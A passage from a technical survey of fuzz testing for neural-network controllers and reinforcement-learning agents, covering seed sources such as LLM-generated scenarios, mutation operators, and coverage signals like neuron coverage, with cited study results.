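Lin and colleagues also mapped the failures of agents trained with eight algorithms on CartPole, Lunar Lander and MountainCar, running up to 100,000 tests on each agent. Within each environment, failures clustered in the region one would expect from the task, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. Isolated failures also occurred elsewhere.

This makes one agent's failures promising seeds for testing another agent on the same task, and each takes only one simulation to try. The evidence is indirect, since the study compares where failures lie but doesn't transfer any between agents. Isolated failures are less likely to carry over. Retraining can also remove old failures and create new ones, as Kang and colleagues found on BipedalWalker, so a pool made only of old failures could miss the new ones and make a retrained agent look better than it is.

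A search that stays close to known failures can miss other failures, even on the same agent. Once QD finds a failure, it mutates it intensively. In CartPole, it found many failures this way but none in a separate region where the cart starts at the far left. Lin and colleagues thought more tests would be unlikely to help.

### Learned generators

A tester can also train a second neural network to produce the seeds. *Generative Model-Based Testing on Decision-Making Policies* (2023) introduces G-Model, which trains a diffusion model in rounds. In each round, the model trains on a sample of random tests and then generates a new batch. To avoid finding many versions of the same failure, G-Model favours tests whose runs end in unfamiliar states. The paper reports more varied failures than earlier methods on five benchmarks, including driving and aircraft collision avoidance.

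The later comparisons are less favourable. G-Model did better than random testing on the CARLA driving agent in the July 2026 comparison, but in Lin and colleagues' MountainCar experiment it found a failure in only one of 20 attempts, at the 23,851st test. The other 19 stopped after 100,000 tests. Lin and colleagues report that the diffusion model did not converge, as other users had also reported, and that it produced starts outside the permitted range. They moved those starts to the nearest edge of the range, but the MountainCar failures were near the middle. The poor result may therefore reflect this implementation more than learned generators in general.

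Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, set out more precisely what such a generator should do. They scale robustness so that it runs from 0 to 1, with every violation counted as 0, and define the critical tests as

$$C_\varepsilon = \{\, x : \rho(x) \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

The ideal generator draws uniformly from $C_0$, the set of all failing tests. Uniformity matters because a generator that always returned the same failing test would have a perfect failure rate but be useless as a source of seeds. This problem, called mode collapse, is common in generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and another learns to judge them.

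Their algorithm, WOGAN, trains a variant of such a network that is less prone to collapse. It starts with no data and collects training examples by running the system. Peltomäki and Porres report that the trained generators produced tests about as varied as uniform random samples but with much lower robustness. Tests with low but positive robustness are also useful because they give a fuzzer near misses to mutate.

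Training a generator requires simulations, so it is worthwhile mainly when the tester will need many seeds or will test several versions of the system. A small change to the controller can make a fixed list of failing tests obsolete. A generator can produce new tests after further training, and Peltomäki and Porres expect that training to take fewer resources than starting again.

### Scenarios from traffic rules

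The sources so far start with a test that is already a list of numbers. For a driving system, someone first has to decide what the scene contains, such as a junction, a stop sign and a lorry. Deng and colleagues estimate that describing one car cutting into another's lane takes about 260 lines in a standard scenario language. The traffic-rule study that Zheng and colleagues summarise in their roadmap is an attempt to automate this work, and *TARGET* describes it in full.

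Deng and colleagues selected 98 rules from the Texas driver handbook, leaving out rules about parking, rules about things other than vehicles, and rules that relied on a figure. GPT-4 then turned each rule into a scenario description in three steps. It first drafted the description using a list of permitted terms and one worked example. It then compared the draft with the rule and corrected any inconsistencies. Finally, it replaced loose wording with permitted terms, for example changing "go straight" to "go forward".

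Deng and colleagues compared the results with descriptions they had written themselves. The first step alone got 71 of the 98 rules completely right, the second raised this to 73 and the third to 90. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 got only about 30 right. Some of GPT-4's remaining errors mixed up what a car was already doing with what it should do next.

An ordinary program then searched a CARLA map for a road with the required features, found routes for the other vehicles and filled in a script. Even after Deng and colleagues added traffic signs and railway tracks to the simulator, it could represent only 54 of the rules. Those rules produced 217 scenarios on eight maps, and 90% of the scenarios ran without errors.

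Tests of four driving systems on the scenarios produced about 700 rule violations, collisions and failures to arrive in time. Zheng and colleagues report in their summary that MMFN did not stop at a stop sign, Autoware hit the vehicle in front, and LAV did not respond to a pedestrian. In the full paper, they trace faults in these systems to MMFN misjudging its own position, Autoware's perception missing stationary objects, and LAV driving so cautiously that it stalled. Developers confirmed the first two causes, and an existing bug report supports the third.

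These finds are useful, but they don't show that rules make better seeds than random scenarios, because none of the study's three research questions compares the two. The systems may have been easy to break, since the study found about 0.8 problems per run across four systems and 217 scenarios. The faults also involve perception and localisation, so they are evidence about complete driving systems rather than specifically about networks that choose the control action.

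A traffic rule also doesn't specify most of the numbers in a test. If a rule mentions fog, the program sets CARLA's fog density to 0.5, and Deng and colleagues leave other values to future work. A network might stop at a sign in that fog but miss it at a density of 0.7. The scenarios would therefore suit a fuzzer, because they supply a legal and meaningful situation whose numbers the fuzzer can vary.

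Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) later published a revised version of *TARGET* in a journal, with more emphasis on the checks against details invented by the language model. A related poster by Tu and Zhang (2025) presents TrafficComposer, which generates scenarios from a written description combined with a traffic image, and proposes using them as seeds for fuzzing.

### Accident records

There is little evidence on how well accidents work as seeds, although they seem an obvious source of difficult situations. Zheng and colleagues showed LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, one frame from a video of a collision. It correctly described two damaged cars, one of them overturned. When asked what caused the collision, it listed common causes such as speeding, distraction and poor visibility.

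A tester cannot build a scenario from that answer, because a simulator needs positions and speeds from before the collision and a picture taken afterwards doesn't contain them. Zheng and colleagues plan to use video, which could at least show how the vehicles moved. Police reports can contain the necessary detail, and an earlier tool, AC3R, builds scenarios from them. According to Deng and colleagues, however, AC3R needs the information about every vehicle in a rigid file format.

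Accident records also mostly describe human drivers' mistakes. A neural network may fail in different situations from a distracted driver, although an icy bend could be difficult for both.

### LLM-Falsifier: a language model proposes the test

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues go further and ask the language model for the numbers themselves. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, needs no initial seeds. It works on the ARCH-COMP benchmarks in a simple loop:

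1. A program assembles a prompt with the range of each input and, depending on the version, other information about the system.
2. The language model returns one test.
3. The simulator runs the test, and a monitor calculates its robustness.
4. If the robustness is negative, the search ends. Otherwise the tool adds the test and its result to the prompt and asks for another.

The prompt keeps the ten most recent tests in order, including the bad ones. Each request costs exactly one simulation.

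Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues wrote four versions of the prompt to find out which information helps. MP1 contains only numbered inputs, their ranges, and the robustness of earlier tests. MP2 adds the STL requirement and the names of the signals, so "dimension 1" becomes "throttle level at 0 seconds". MP3 adds sampled values of the output, such as the car's speed at several moments. MP4 adds the critical time (the moment that determined the robustness) and the output at that moment.

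In the braking example, the critical time is simply when the car was closest to the obstacle. For an "always" requirement in general, it is

$$\tau(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) = \tau(\varphi, t^*), \qquad t^* = \arg\min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} \rho(\varphi, t').$$

For "eventually", the minimum becomes a maximum. If $\varphi$ contains its own time operator, the rule applies to that operator too. The paper's example requires every moment in the first 10 seconds to be followed, 1 to 3 seconds later, by a moment with $x \ge 0$. The margin is smallest for the moment $t = 2$, but the value of $x$ that determines this margin occurs at $t = 3$. A search should therefore try to lower $x$ at 3 seconds, which reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54.

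#### What the names contributed

The comparison of the four prompts used gpt-5-nano with low reasoning effort, mainly to save money. Each search had a budget of 100 simulations. The table gives the number of successful searches out of ten, with the average number of simulations in the successful ones in brackets.

| Requirement | MP1: numbers only | MP2: names and requirement | MP3: output values | MP4: critical time |
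|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed) | 9 (25.2) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.4) | 10 (1.2) |
| AT6a (speed at low engine speed) | 7 (42.6) | 9 (33.9) | 10 (15.3) | 10 (9.7) |
| CC3 (gaps between cars) | 10 (14.7) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| CC5 (gaps between cars) | 10 (12.0) | 5 (59.0) | 4 (49.5) | 7 (29.0) |
| NNx (neural) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) | 10 (1.0) |
| NN, NNβ and SC (neural) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

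On AT1, adding the names and the requirement cut the average from 25.2 simulations to 1.4. The actual reduction is slightly larger, because the 25.2 excludes a search that failed after using all 100 simulations. The names and the requirement helped because anyone who knows what a throttle does can use them to suggest a test with high throttle and low brake. The output of gpt-oss-20b, an open model that Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues also tried, contains this reasoning: "Need high throttle and low brake to exceed 120 speed."

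For AT6a, by contrast, the car has to exceed a speed of 35 within 4 seconds while its engine speed stays at or below 3,000 for 30 seconds, and full throttle would presumably break the second condition. Most of the improvement on AT6a came from the output values and the critical time, which helped the model adjust its earlier attempts.

More information did not always help. On CC5, MP1 succeeded in every search, but adding names and the requirement halved the number of successes. A plausible but wrong assumption about how the cars behave may have kept the model from trying some tests.

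#### Results on neural controllers

The main experiment used the full prompt with gpt-5-mini at high reasoning effort. LLM-Falsifier ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements, and on six of them its first test violated the requirement in every search. Thirteen of the 14 were among the 17 requirements on conventional systems. Of the four requirements on neural-network-controlled systems, it falsified NNx with its first test in every search and NN in one search of ten, after 97 simulations. It never falsified NNβ or SC.

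On the NN requirement, the language model probably did worse than random sampling, and its smaller budget of 100 simulations, compared with 1,500 for the competition tools, doesn't explain the result. Random sampling needed 38.6 simulations on average, so it would succeed within 100 about 93% of the time, or about 30% of the time at the lower rate seen with the prescribed signal format. The language model's failures on NNβ and SC are weaker evidence against it because random sampling also found no violations there, although FReaK found violations of both in fewer than 50 simulations on average.

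Meaningful names can't explain the success on NNx either, since gpt-5-nano also broke it at the first attempt with MP1, when the model had only numbered inputs and their ranges, with no requirement or earlier results. It may have succeeded because language models asked for a point in a range tend to choose round values, such as a limit or the midpoint, and repeat them for every input. Uniform sampling almost never produces such a test. If so, a tester could get the same result without a language model by adding a few tests at the limits and the midpoint to every pool. PRT applies the same idea more systematically by sampling more often near the ends of the range.

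The neural results again come from only two networks, and LLM-Falsifier also failed on two conventional requirements about gear changes, where robustness stays at fixed levels and gives little guidance. It is therefore too early to conclude that semantic seeds don't work on neural controllers. There is still reason to expect less from them, because names such as "throttle" and "speed" carry information about the plant, and so about which tasks are hard, but couldn't reveal that training had left a fault between 70 and 72 m.

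Stronger language models might do better. On CCx, a requirement on the gaps between cars, gpt-5-nano succeeded in one of ten searches and gpt-5-mini in all ten, though gpt-5-mini also used more reasoning effort. None of the three models was among the strongest available when the paper appeared in September 2026. However, all the benchmarks are public, so descriptions of them may have been in the models' training data. Performance on a company's private controller could therefore be worse.

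Proposing tests with a language model also takes time. On the automatic transmission, one round took 4.4 seconds with gpt-oss-20b, 10.9 with gpt-5-nano and 81.8 with gpt-5-mini. If a simulation takes 30 seconds and gpt-5-mini adds about 80, a tester could run between three and four random tests in the time it takes to generate and run one from the model.

It therefore makes sense to ask a language model for the first few tests and leave the small adjustments to another method. *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies* (2024), which also uses a language model to generate tests, notes that such models are weak at fine adjustment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues likewise suggest combining their tool with numerical search. Neither LLM-Falsifier nor *TARGET* passes its tests to a fuzzer, so these studies do not test whether a fuzzer finds more faults in a neural controller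 when it starts from such seeds. An experiment could settle this by giving the same fuzzer two seed pools of equal size, one random and one from the language model, and counting the simulations spent preparing each.

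## Choosing how to change a test

Even a good seed is of little use if most changes to it produce the same run again or a test that makes no sense. Flipping single bits of the input, a common mutation in fuzzers for ordinary programs, does both on the braking controller. A computer usually stores a speed of 15 m/s as 64 bits: one for the sign, 11 for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and 52 for the digits. If the tester is interested in speeds from 10 to 25 m/s, the 64 possible flips have these results:

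| Bit that changes | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sign or exponent | 12 | A speed outside the range, such as −15, 3.75 or 240 m/s |
| One of the last 43 digits | 43 | A change of less than 0.01 m/s |
| One of the first nine digits | 9 | A usable speed between 11 and 15.5 m/s |

A speed of −15 can be a good test of a program that reads files, because the program should reject it. The braking network outputs a brake pressure for any number instead of rejecting invalid ones, so that output at −15 m/s shows nothing about how it drives.

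Random noise causes similar trouble in tests with many interdependent parts. In a driving scenario, for example, randomly changing one feature might put a pedestrian inside a parked car. Zhong, Kaiser and Ray (2021) point out in *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* that the simulator eventually rejects such scenarios, but that making and checking them uses up much of the testing budget.

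A tester can also add noise during a run, for example by changing the network's distance reading from 40 m to 25 m. *A Search-Based Testing Approach* (2022) warns that attacks on an agent's states or actions often lead to unrealistic states of the environment. These attacks also measure how well the agent withstands disturbances rather than whether it meets its requirements in normal use. Lin and colleagues avoid the problem by changing nothing after the agent's first action.

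### Small changes to the initial state

The simplest suitable operator adds a small random amount to one or more numbers in the initial state. It needs only a permitted range and a maximum step for each number. MDPFuzz uses this operator, as does Delta, a tool by He and colleagues.

Step size matters a great deal. Suppose a seed starts the car 75 m from the obstacle at 20.1 m/s, just outside the invented fault, which covers 70 to 72 m and 20.0 to 20.3 m/s. The fuzzer raises or lowers both the distance and the speed by a random amount, up to the maximum step.

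| Largest step | Chance of hitting the fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m and 0.01 m/s | 0 | Every run is almost identical to the seed's |
| 5 m and 0.5 m/s | 6% | Little |
| 50 m and 10 m/s | 0.03% | 15% of starts are too close to stop in time, and 25% are beyond the sensor's 100 m range |

A new random test from the range used earlier hits this fault 0.1% of the time, so the largest step is worse than using no seed. With the smallest step, the fuzzer would need at least 30 mutations in the right direction, and the robustness values near this fault don't indicate which direction that is.

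The fuzzer also has to handle changes that push a value outside the permitted range. If it moves such values back to the nearest limit, too many tests start there. For example, with a limit of 100 m, a seed at 98 m and a step of 5 m, 30% of the mutated tests would start at exactly 100 m. The fuzzer can avoid this by drawing a new change instead. Some features, such as the weather in CARLA, come from a fixed list, so the fuzzer has to pick another entry rather than add a small amount.

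When a test has many numbers, changing one at a time can find a failure in far fewer attempts than redrawing them all. The earlier failure, for example, requires each of ten numbers to lie in a particular tenth of its range. If a seed already has nine of them right, a fuzzer that redraws one number chosen at random finds the failure once in 100 attempts on average, compared with once in 10 billion if it redraws all ten. This helps only if something led the fuzzer to keep that seed.

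Testers sometimes fix one value in the starting state to avoid unsolvable tests, but this can also exclude solvable ones. In MountainCar, Kang and colleagues changed only the car's position and kept its velocity fixed, because they considered a start at the bottom of the valley with no velocity invalid. Lin and colleagues treated almost the same start as the hardest test in their range and report that a controller can pass it. Both studies allowed 200 steps to reach the top, so unless their versions of the environment differ in some important way, fixing the velocity excluded a difficult but solvable test.

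Small steps also keep tests close to their seeds. Lin and colleagues measured the spread of 10,000 tests from each method by their differential entropy,

$$H = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the density of tests at each point. A higher value means a wider spread. In MountainCar, $H$ was 0.016 for random testing and −0.577 for MDPFuzz. Since $e^{-0.577-0.016} \approx 0.55$, MDPFuzz's tests were about as spread out as tests drawn evenly from 55% of the range. CureFuzz's were close to random, at 95%. The concentration paid off for MDPFuzz, which needed the fewest further tests to find a failure in that environment, but it would be a handicap if the failures were isolated and far from the seeds.

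### Changing a signal over time

If the obstacle is a moving lorry, the test also contains the lorry's speed over time. At ten values a second, a 20-second test has 200 speed values. If the fuzzer adds independent noise of up to 1 m/s in either direction to each value, the changes mostly cancel out. The lorry's final position typically shifts by only about 0.8 m, which makes the noise nearly useless. It is also unrealistic, because the lorry would need accelerations of up to 20 m/s² to follow the new speeds, which no lorry can manage.

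Control points solve both problems. If the tester sets the speed only at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 seconds, the signal has five numbers. Between two points, linear interpolation gives the speed as

$$u(t) = u_i + \frac{t - t_i}{t_{i+1} - t_i}\,(u_{i+1} - u_i).$$

Raising the value at 10 seconds by 1 m/s now changes the speed smoothly between 5 and 15 seconds. The lorry ends up 5 m further along the road, and its acceleration changes by only 0.2 m/s².

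The fuzzer still has to check that the plant can follow the signal. If the lorry can accelerate or brake at no more than $a_{\max}$, neighbouring points must satisfy

$$|u_{i+1} - u_i| \le a_{\max}\,(t_{i+1} - t_i).$$

With an acceleration limit of 6 m/s², speeds at points 5 seconds apart can differ by up to 30 m/s, so the limit hardly matters. But speeds at points 1 second apart can differ by only 6 m/s, and a fuzzer that ignores the limit will produce speed changes that are impossible for a lorry.

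With points 5 seconds apart, the lorry can't brake sharply for one second and then speed up again, so the fuzzer will never find a fault that needs this manoeuvre. Spacing of 1 second allows it but raises the number of points from 5 to 21. The choice of spacing can matter more than the search method, as the results for AT51 with two signal formats suggested.

The timing of a change matters too, because an input can affect only what happens after it. If the car had a near miss at 8 seconds, changing the lorry's speed at 5 seconds may undo it. Changing the speed at 15 seconds leaves the first 10 seconds as they were, so the fuzzer can build on the near miss. *Coverage Guided Fuzz Testing* (2022) presents CPS-Fuzz, a fuzzer whose mutation strategy takes this into account. On autonomous racing software, it caused crashes at more places around the track than three other fuzzers did. CPS-Fuzz also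 used a new coverage measure and a new rule for choosing seeds, so the mutation strategy may explain only part of the improvement.

A fixed timetable can also fail to produce the situation the tester wants. A pedestrian who steps out after 5 seconds may be directly in front of one car and far behind a faster one. In the scenarios of Zhong and colleagues, each moving object starts to act when its triggering event occurs. For example, a pedestrian can step out when the car comes within 20 m, and the fuzzer can mutate that distance. The encounter then happens even if the controller behaves differently than it did in the seed's run.

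### Following a gradient

All these operators choose the direction of a change at random. A gradient gives the direction in which a function rises or falls fastest, so with the gradient of the robustness, a fuzzer could move the start straight towards a failure. But robustness depends on the whole run, including the plant, and most simulators do not supply gradients. Gradient-guided fuzzers therefore use the gradient of a different function.

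#### DRLFuzz and the agent's own predictions

DRLFuzz, which Wan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, introduced, uses a network that some reinforcement-learning agents already contain. A Q-network predicts $Q(s, a)$, the total reward that the agent will collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. (A discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.) After one step, the agent has received a reward $r$ and reached a new state $s'$, so it can check its earlier prediction against a better-informed one. The gap is called the temporal-difference error:

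$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a).$$

As Guo and colleagues explain in their survey, DRLFuzz mutates a test so as to make this gap larger. The idea is that the agent's predictions are likely to disagree in parts of the state space that it explored too little during training. In its basic form, a mutation of this kind is

$$s_0 \leftarrow s_0 + \eta\,\nabla_{s_0} |\delta|,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size.

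Suppose the braking agent earns a reward of 1 for stopping safely and 0 otherwise, without discounting. At the start it predicts 0.9, and one step later it predicts 0.7 without having received any reward. The error is −0.2, and the gradient shows whether starting slightly closer or faster would increase the disagreement.

Wan and colleagues report that DRLFuzz generated 60% more failed tests than random search in general, and that the failed tests were 4.6% to 14.1% further apart on average. These gains are useful, but it's hard to know how much of them came from the gradient, because DRLFuzz also favours seeds that reached new coverage or earned little reward. MDPFuzz, which mutates without a gradient, also found more crashes than random testing in experiments by Kang and colleagues, though with different agents and budgets.

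The operator needs access to a Q-network, which many policies don't have. It also relies on the agent's predictions disagreeing with each other, but they can agree and still be wrong. If the braking agent predicts 0.95 at 71 m and 0.95 again one step later, the error is 0 even though the car is going to crash. The gradient then doesn't guide the fuzzer toward that state.

#### AutoFuzz and a second network

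Zhong and colleagues had earlier used gradients in AutoFuzz without looking inside the controller at all. AutoFuzz trains a separate neural network on the results of past tests and differentiates that. One generation works as follows:

1. Run a batch of driving scenarios and record which ones led to a new traffic violation.
2. Train a classifier on all the results so far, to predict whether a scenario will produce another new violation.
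3. Rank fresh candidates by the classifier's confidence and keep the top ones.
4. Adjust the less promising of these by following the classifier's gradient, so that its confidence rises.
5. Move any scenario that breaks a rule back to the nearest one that obeys all the rules, and run the new batch.

The rules in step 5 come from the simulator's programming interface and from the tester, who might require the lorry to start at least 10 m ahead of the car. If a gradient step puts the car at 45 m along the road and the lorry at 50 m, the gap is only 5 m. AutoFuzz's correction looks for the permitted values closest to the ones that the gradient suggested,

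$$x' = \arg\min_{z \,\in\, \text{permitted}} \lVert z - \hat{x} \rVert,$$

and here that puts the car at 42.5 m and the lorry at 52.5 m. The scenario is legal again, and as much as possible of the change survives.

Each scenario took 30 to 50 seconds to simulate, so choosing scenarios well was worth some extra computing time. In five types of scenario, AutoFuzz found on average 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the best of the other methods. Zhong and colleagues counted two violations as distinct only if their scenarios differed by more than a set threshold. When they retrained the learned controller on the failures, its violations fell by 75% to 100%.

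But only one of the four controllers was learned. Two followed hand-written rules and the fourth was an industrial system, so the averages are weak evidence about whether the method suits neural networks.

The classifier may also work poorly where it would help a fuzzer most. Zhong and colleagues describe a case where a small change in the speed of the vehicle ahead turned a safe run into a violation, and a classifier needs many examples to learn such a sharp boundary. If the controller fails once in a thousand tests, the first few hundred runs may contain no failure to learn from. A test can also obey the rules and still be unfair. Zhong and colleagues note that anyone can cause a crash by placing a stationary object in the car's path.

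### Changes derived from control theory

Engineers who design conventional controllers often have a mathematical model of the plant, and a fuzzer can use it to decide which changes are likely to cause trouble. One tool for this is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number $V(x)$ that works like stored energy. It is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run of a system that is settling down:

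$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} < 0 \ \text{ for } x \ne x^*.$$

A simple example is a drone that should hover at a fixed height. If $e$ is its height error and the controller reduces the error at a rate proportional to its size, then $\dot{e} = -ke$ for some positive $k$. With $V = e^2$, the rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2e\dot{e} = -2ke^2,$$

which is negative whenever the drone is off target. A drone that starts 2 m too high has $V = 4$, and $V$ should only fall from there. If $V$ instead climbs to 6.25, the drone is now 2.5 m off and something has gone wrong, possibly long before a crash. The same function can guide mutation, since a change that makes $V$ rise, or fall more slowly, pushes the system towards instability.

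Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConTest*, built a fuzzer that uses Lyapunov functions both to detect problems and to choose mutations. They also guarantee how effectively it finds bugs, provided that the error in the control model stays within a known bound. On ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used control programs for drones and other robotic vehicles, ConTest found 253 input validation bugs, where a program accepts an input that it should have refused. Of these, 58 were previously unknown, and the vendors acknowledged 54.

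ArduPilot and PX4 use PID control rather than neural networks. PID control is a standard method that calculates each correction from the current error, its build-up over time and its rate of change. *RouthSearch*, which looks for unsafe settings of the three PID parameters in the same two programs, provides further evidence that conventional controllers can also be hard to fuzz. It found 3,853 unsafe combinations in 48 hours, while an existing fuzzer, PGFuzz, found 449.

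Applying ConTest's idea to a neural network is harder because the tester needs a Lyapunov function for the network and plant together, and training doesn't provide one. A tester could borrow a function from a conventional controller for the same plant, but the network may solve the task differently. In MountainCar, for example, the squared distance to the top rises when the car rolls backwards to gain speed, so a fuzzer using it as $V$ would report correct behaviour as a fault. The guarantee would not carry over either, unless somebody could bound the difference between the borrowed model and the real system.

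### Changing camera images

A controller that reads a camera image may receive tens of thousands of numbers at each step, and few random changes to them produce an image a camera could record. Testers have therefore used recognisable changes such as altered brightness, blur, rain or fog. Guo and colleagues describe how DeepHunter, a fuzzer for image networks, also limits how many pixels may change and by how much. These limits keep the picture close to the original but rule out adding new content, such as a lorry.

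A fuzzer can make larger changes with a generative model, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into an image. If the model is well trained, nearby codes produce similar and realistic images, so the fuzzer can mutate the code instead of the image. TACTIC, another tool in Guo and colleagues' survey, applies this to driving. It represents conditions such as the weather by a code and searches for codes that make the steering angle deviate the most.

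A realistic image can still be invalid. If a code lies between a "3" and an "8", the resulting picture may not be clearly either digit, and a classifier can't be blamed for its answer. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, measured how often this happens and whether a technique called truncation reduces it. Truncation moves each code $w$ towards the average code $\bar{w}$:

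$$w' = \bar{w} + \psi\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 < \psi \le 1.$$

At $\psi = 1$ nothing changes. Smaller values produce more typical images but less variety.

The search starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly. It then blends in features of a rival class and repeatedly halves the range of blending strengths to find the weakest blend that changes the classifier's answer. A program discards images that differ too much from the original, and people check whether the rest still plausibly belong to the original class. Merabishvili and colleagues collected 25 such images for each setting. The "adaptive" setting lowers $\psi$ step by step until a code becomes usable.

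| Images | Invalid without truncation | Invalid at $\psi = 0.6$ | Invalid with adaptive truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 56% | 20% | 40% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 8% | 4% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 48% | 32% | 48% |

More than half of the untruncated digits were invalid even though they had passed the automatic checks, so a tester who relied on those checks would have reported many failures that weren't the classifier's fault. Truncation clearly helped on the digits, but the improvement on the photographs, from 13 to 17 valid images out of 25, could be chance.

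Fewer invalid images did not always mean a shorter search. On the digits, the search needed about 46 starting codes for each valid failure without truncation, 23 at $\psi = 0.6$ and 11 with adaptive truncation. Adaptive truncation also produced the most varied digits, and $\psi = 0.6$ the least. A tester with plenty of people to review the images might prefer adaptive truncation despite its higher share of invalid images.

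These experiments tested classifiers on single images, so the percentages can't be applied directly to a closed loop. The braking controller would see 50 images in 5 seconds. If each had an independent 20% chance of being invalid, all 50 would be valid in only about one run in 70,000. In practice, a tester would probably keep one code for the weather throughout the run, so the images would tend to be valid or invalid together. A single invalid image also might not matter, since the controller can often recover at the next step. It is not yet known how many invalid images a run can contain before its result becomes meaningless.

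Successive images also have to be consistent with each other. If the network brakes, the lorry in the next image must be in the right place for the car's new speed, and a generative model that generates each frame separately won't ensure that. A small change to the code could also shift a lane marking, which would change the correct steering angle. TACTIC looks for large steering deviations, but the driving experiments of Ul Haq and colleagues showed that errors on single images can be poor predictors of failures in a complete run.

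### What each operator needs

| Operator | What the tester needs | Typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Bit flips | Only the input's format | Values outside the range or almost unchanged |
| Small changes to the initial state | A range and a suitable step for each number | Repeats of the seed's run, or hopeless starts |
| Changes to control points | The spacing of the points and how fast the signal can change | Missed short events, or signals that the plant can't follow |
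| Gradient of the agent's Q-network (DRLFuzz) | Access to a Q-network | No guidance where the agent is consistently wrong |
| Gradient of a separate classifier (AutoFuzz) | Rules for valid scenarios and results from earlier runs | Too few failures to learn from |
| Lyapunov function (ConTest) | A control model of the whole system | No suitable function for a neural controller, or false alarms from a borrowed one |
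| Changes to a latent code | A generative model of suitable images, and people to check them | Invalid images, or frames that don't fit together |

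## Choosing the signal that guides the search

After running a mutated test, a fuzzer has to decide whether to keep it as a seed. Fuzzers for ordinary programs keep tests that reach new code, but a neural network runs the same code for every input, so testing one requires a different signal. That signal can come from inside the network (which neurons a test activates), from the run (how unfamiliar its states are) or from the result (how low the reward or robustness was).

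### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as a counterpart to code coverage. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold $t$ in at least one test. The coverage of a set of tests $T$ is the share of neurons that count as covered:

$$\text{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n : h_n(x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T\}|}{\text{number of neurons}}.$$

Suppose the braking network has three hidden neurons, which respond to the distance $d$ and the speed $v$, and the threshold is 2:

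$$h_1 = \max(0,\, v - 12), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, 60 - d), \qquad h_3 = \max(0,\, d - 50).$$

At 80 m and 15 m/s, the outputs are 3, 0 and 30, so coverage is 67%. At 40 m and 15 m/s, they are 3, 20 and 0. The second neuron is now covered too, so coverage reaches 100%.

In a closed loop, the first test alone covers the whole network. A car that starts 80 m from the obstacle and stops 25 m from it activates the second neuron on the way. After this ordinary passing run, no later test can raise neuron coverage. A larger network takes longer to cover fully, but the measure still ignores which neurons are active together.

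Finer versions of the measure reach their maximum more slowly. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) describes k-multisection coverage, which divides each neuron's range of outputs during training into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that the tests reach. If the second neuron ranged from 0 to 60 in training and $k = 3$, the run that stops at 25 m leaves the section from 40 to 60 empty. A run that stops at 10 m reaches 50, so the fuzzer keeps it. The new coverage coincides with a closer approach only because this neuron happens to measure distance.

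### Does higher neuron coverage find more faults?

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated images to raise neuron coverage. They found that higher coverage went with fewer detected defects and less natural images.

There is also some evidence from controllers. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study by Trujillo and others of two Q-networks playing MountainCar. High neuron coverage was not associated with high reward, and an agent could reach full coverage by exploring too much. The study measured reward rather than faults, so it is only indirect evidence about testing.

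In *FuzzInsight*, from October 2026, Vekariya and colleagues compared seven coverage measures by combining each with three ways of picking seeds and four sets of images, for a total of 84 setups. The measures led to similar coverage and similar improvements after retraining, but their running times were very different. The fastest, latent space class dispersion, compares an image's internal representation with the average for each class, and took about 2 hours on average. Neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and k-multisection coverage took more than two days.

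The rule for picking seeds also made a large difference. The share of available seeds that led to a misclassification was 7% with TensorFuzz's rule, 65% with DeepHunter's, and 78% with a new rule that spreads the mutations more evenly.

All seven measures are forms of coverage, so the study can't show whether a fuzzer guided by any of them works better than one with no coverage guidance. Its experiments also used only image classifiers. The measure that takes the least computation needs classes to compare against, and a controller that outputs a continuous brake pressure has none.

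A network's internal values may still contain useful information. In *MDPFuzz*, starting states that led to a crash produced different activation patterns from normal starting states in every model tested. A detector trained on these patterns reached an AUC above 0.78, meaning it ranked a random crashing case above a random normal one more than 78% of the time. Counting how many neurons have ever been active discards most of that information.

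### FalsifAI and coverage over time

Neuron coverage treats each input separately, while a controller runs its network many times in a row. FalsifAI, a falsification tool for neural controllers, measures how the neurons behave over a run. *FalsifAI* (2023), the journal paper on the tool, argues that robustness depends only on the system's output and so can't show whether the tests have explored the network's behaviour over time.

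A poster by Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, also titled *FalsifAI*, lists eight coverage criteria in three families:

| Family | When a neuron counts as covered |
|---|---|
| Instant (2 criteria) | At some moment, its output exceeds a threshold or is among the $k$ highest |
| Interval (2) | The same holds without a break for a minimum time |
| Differential (4) | Its output rises or falls by more than a threshold within an interval, or rises or falls steadily |

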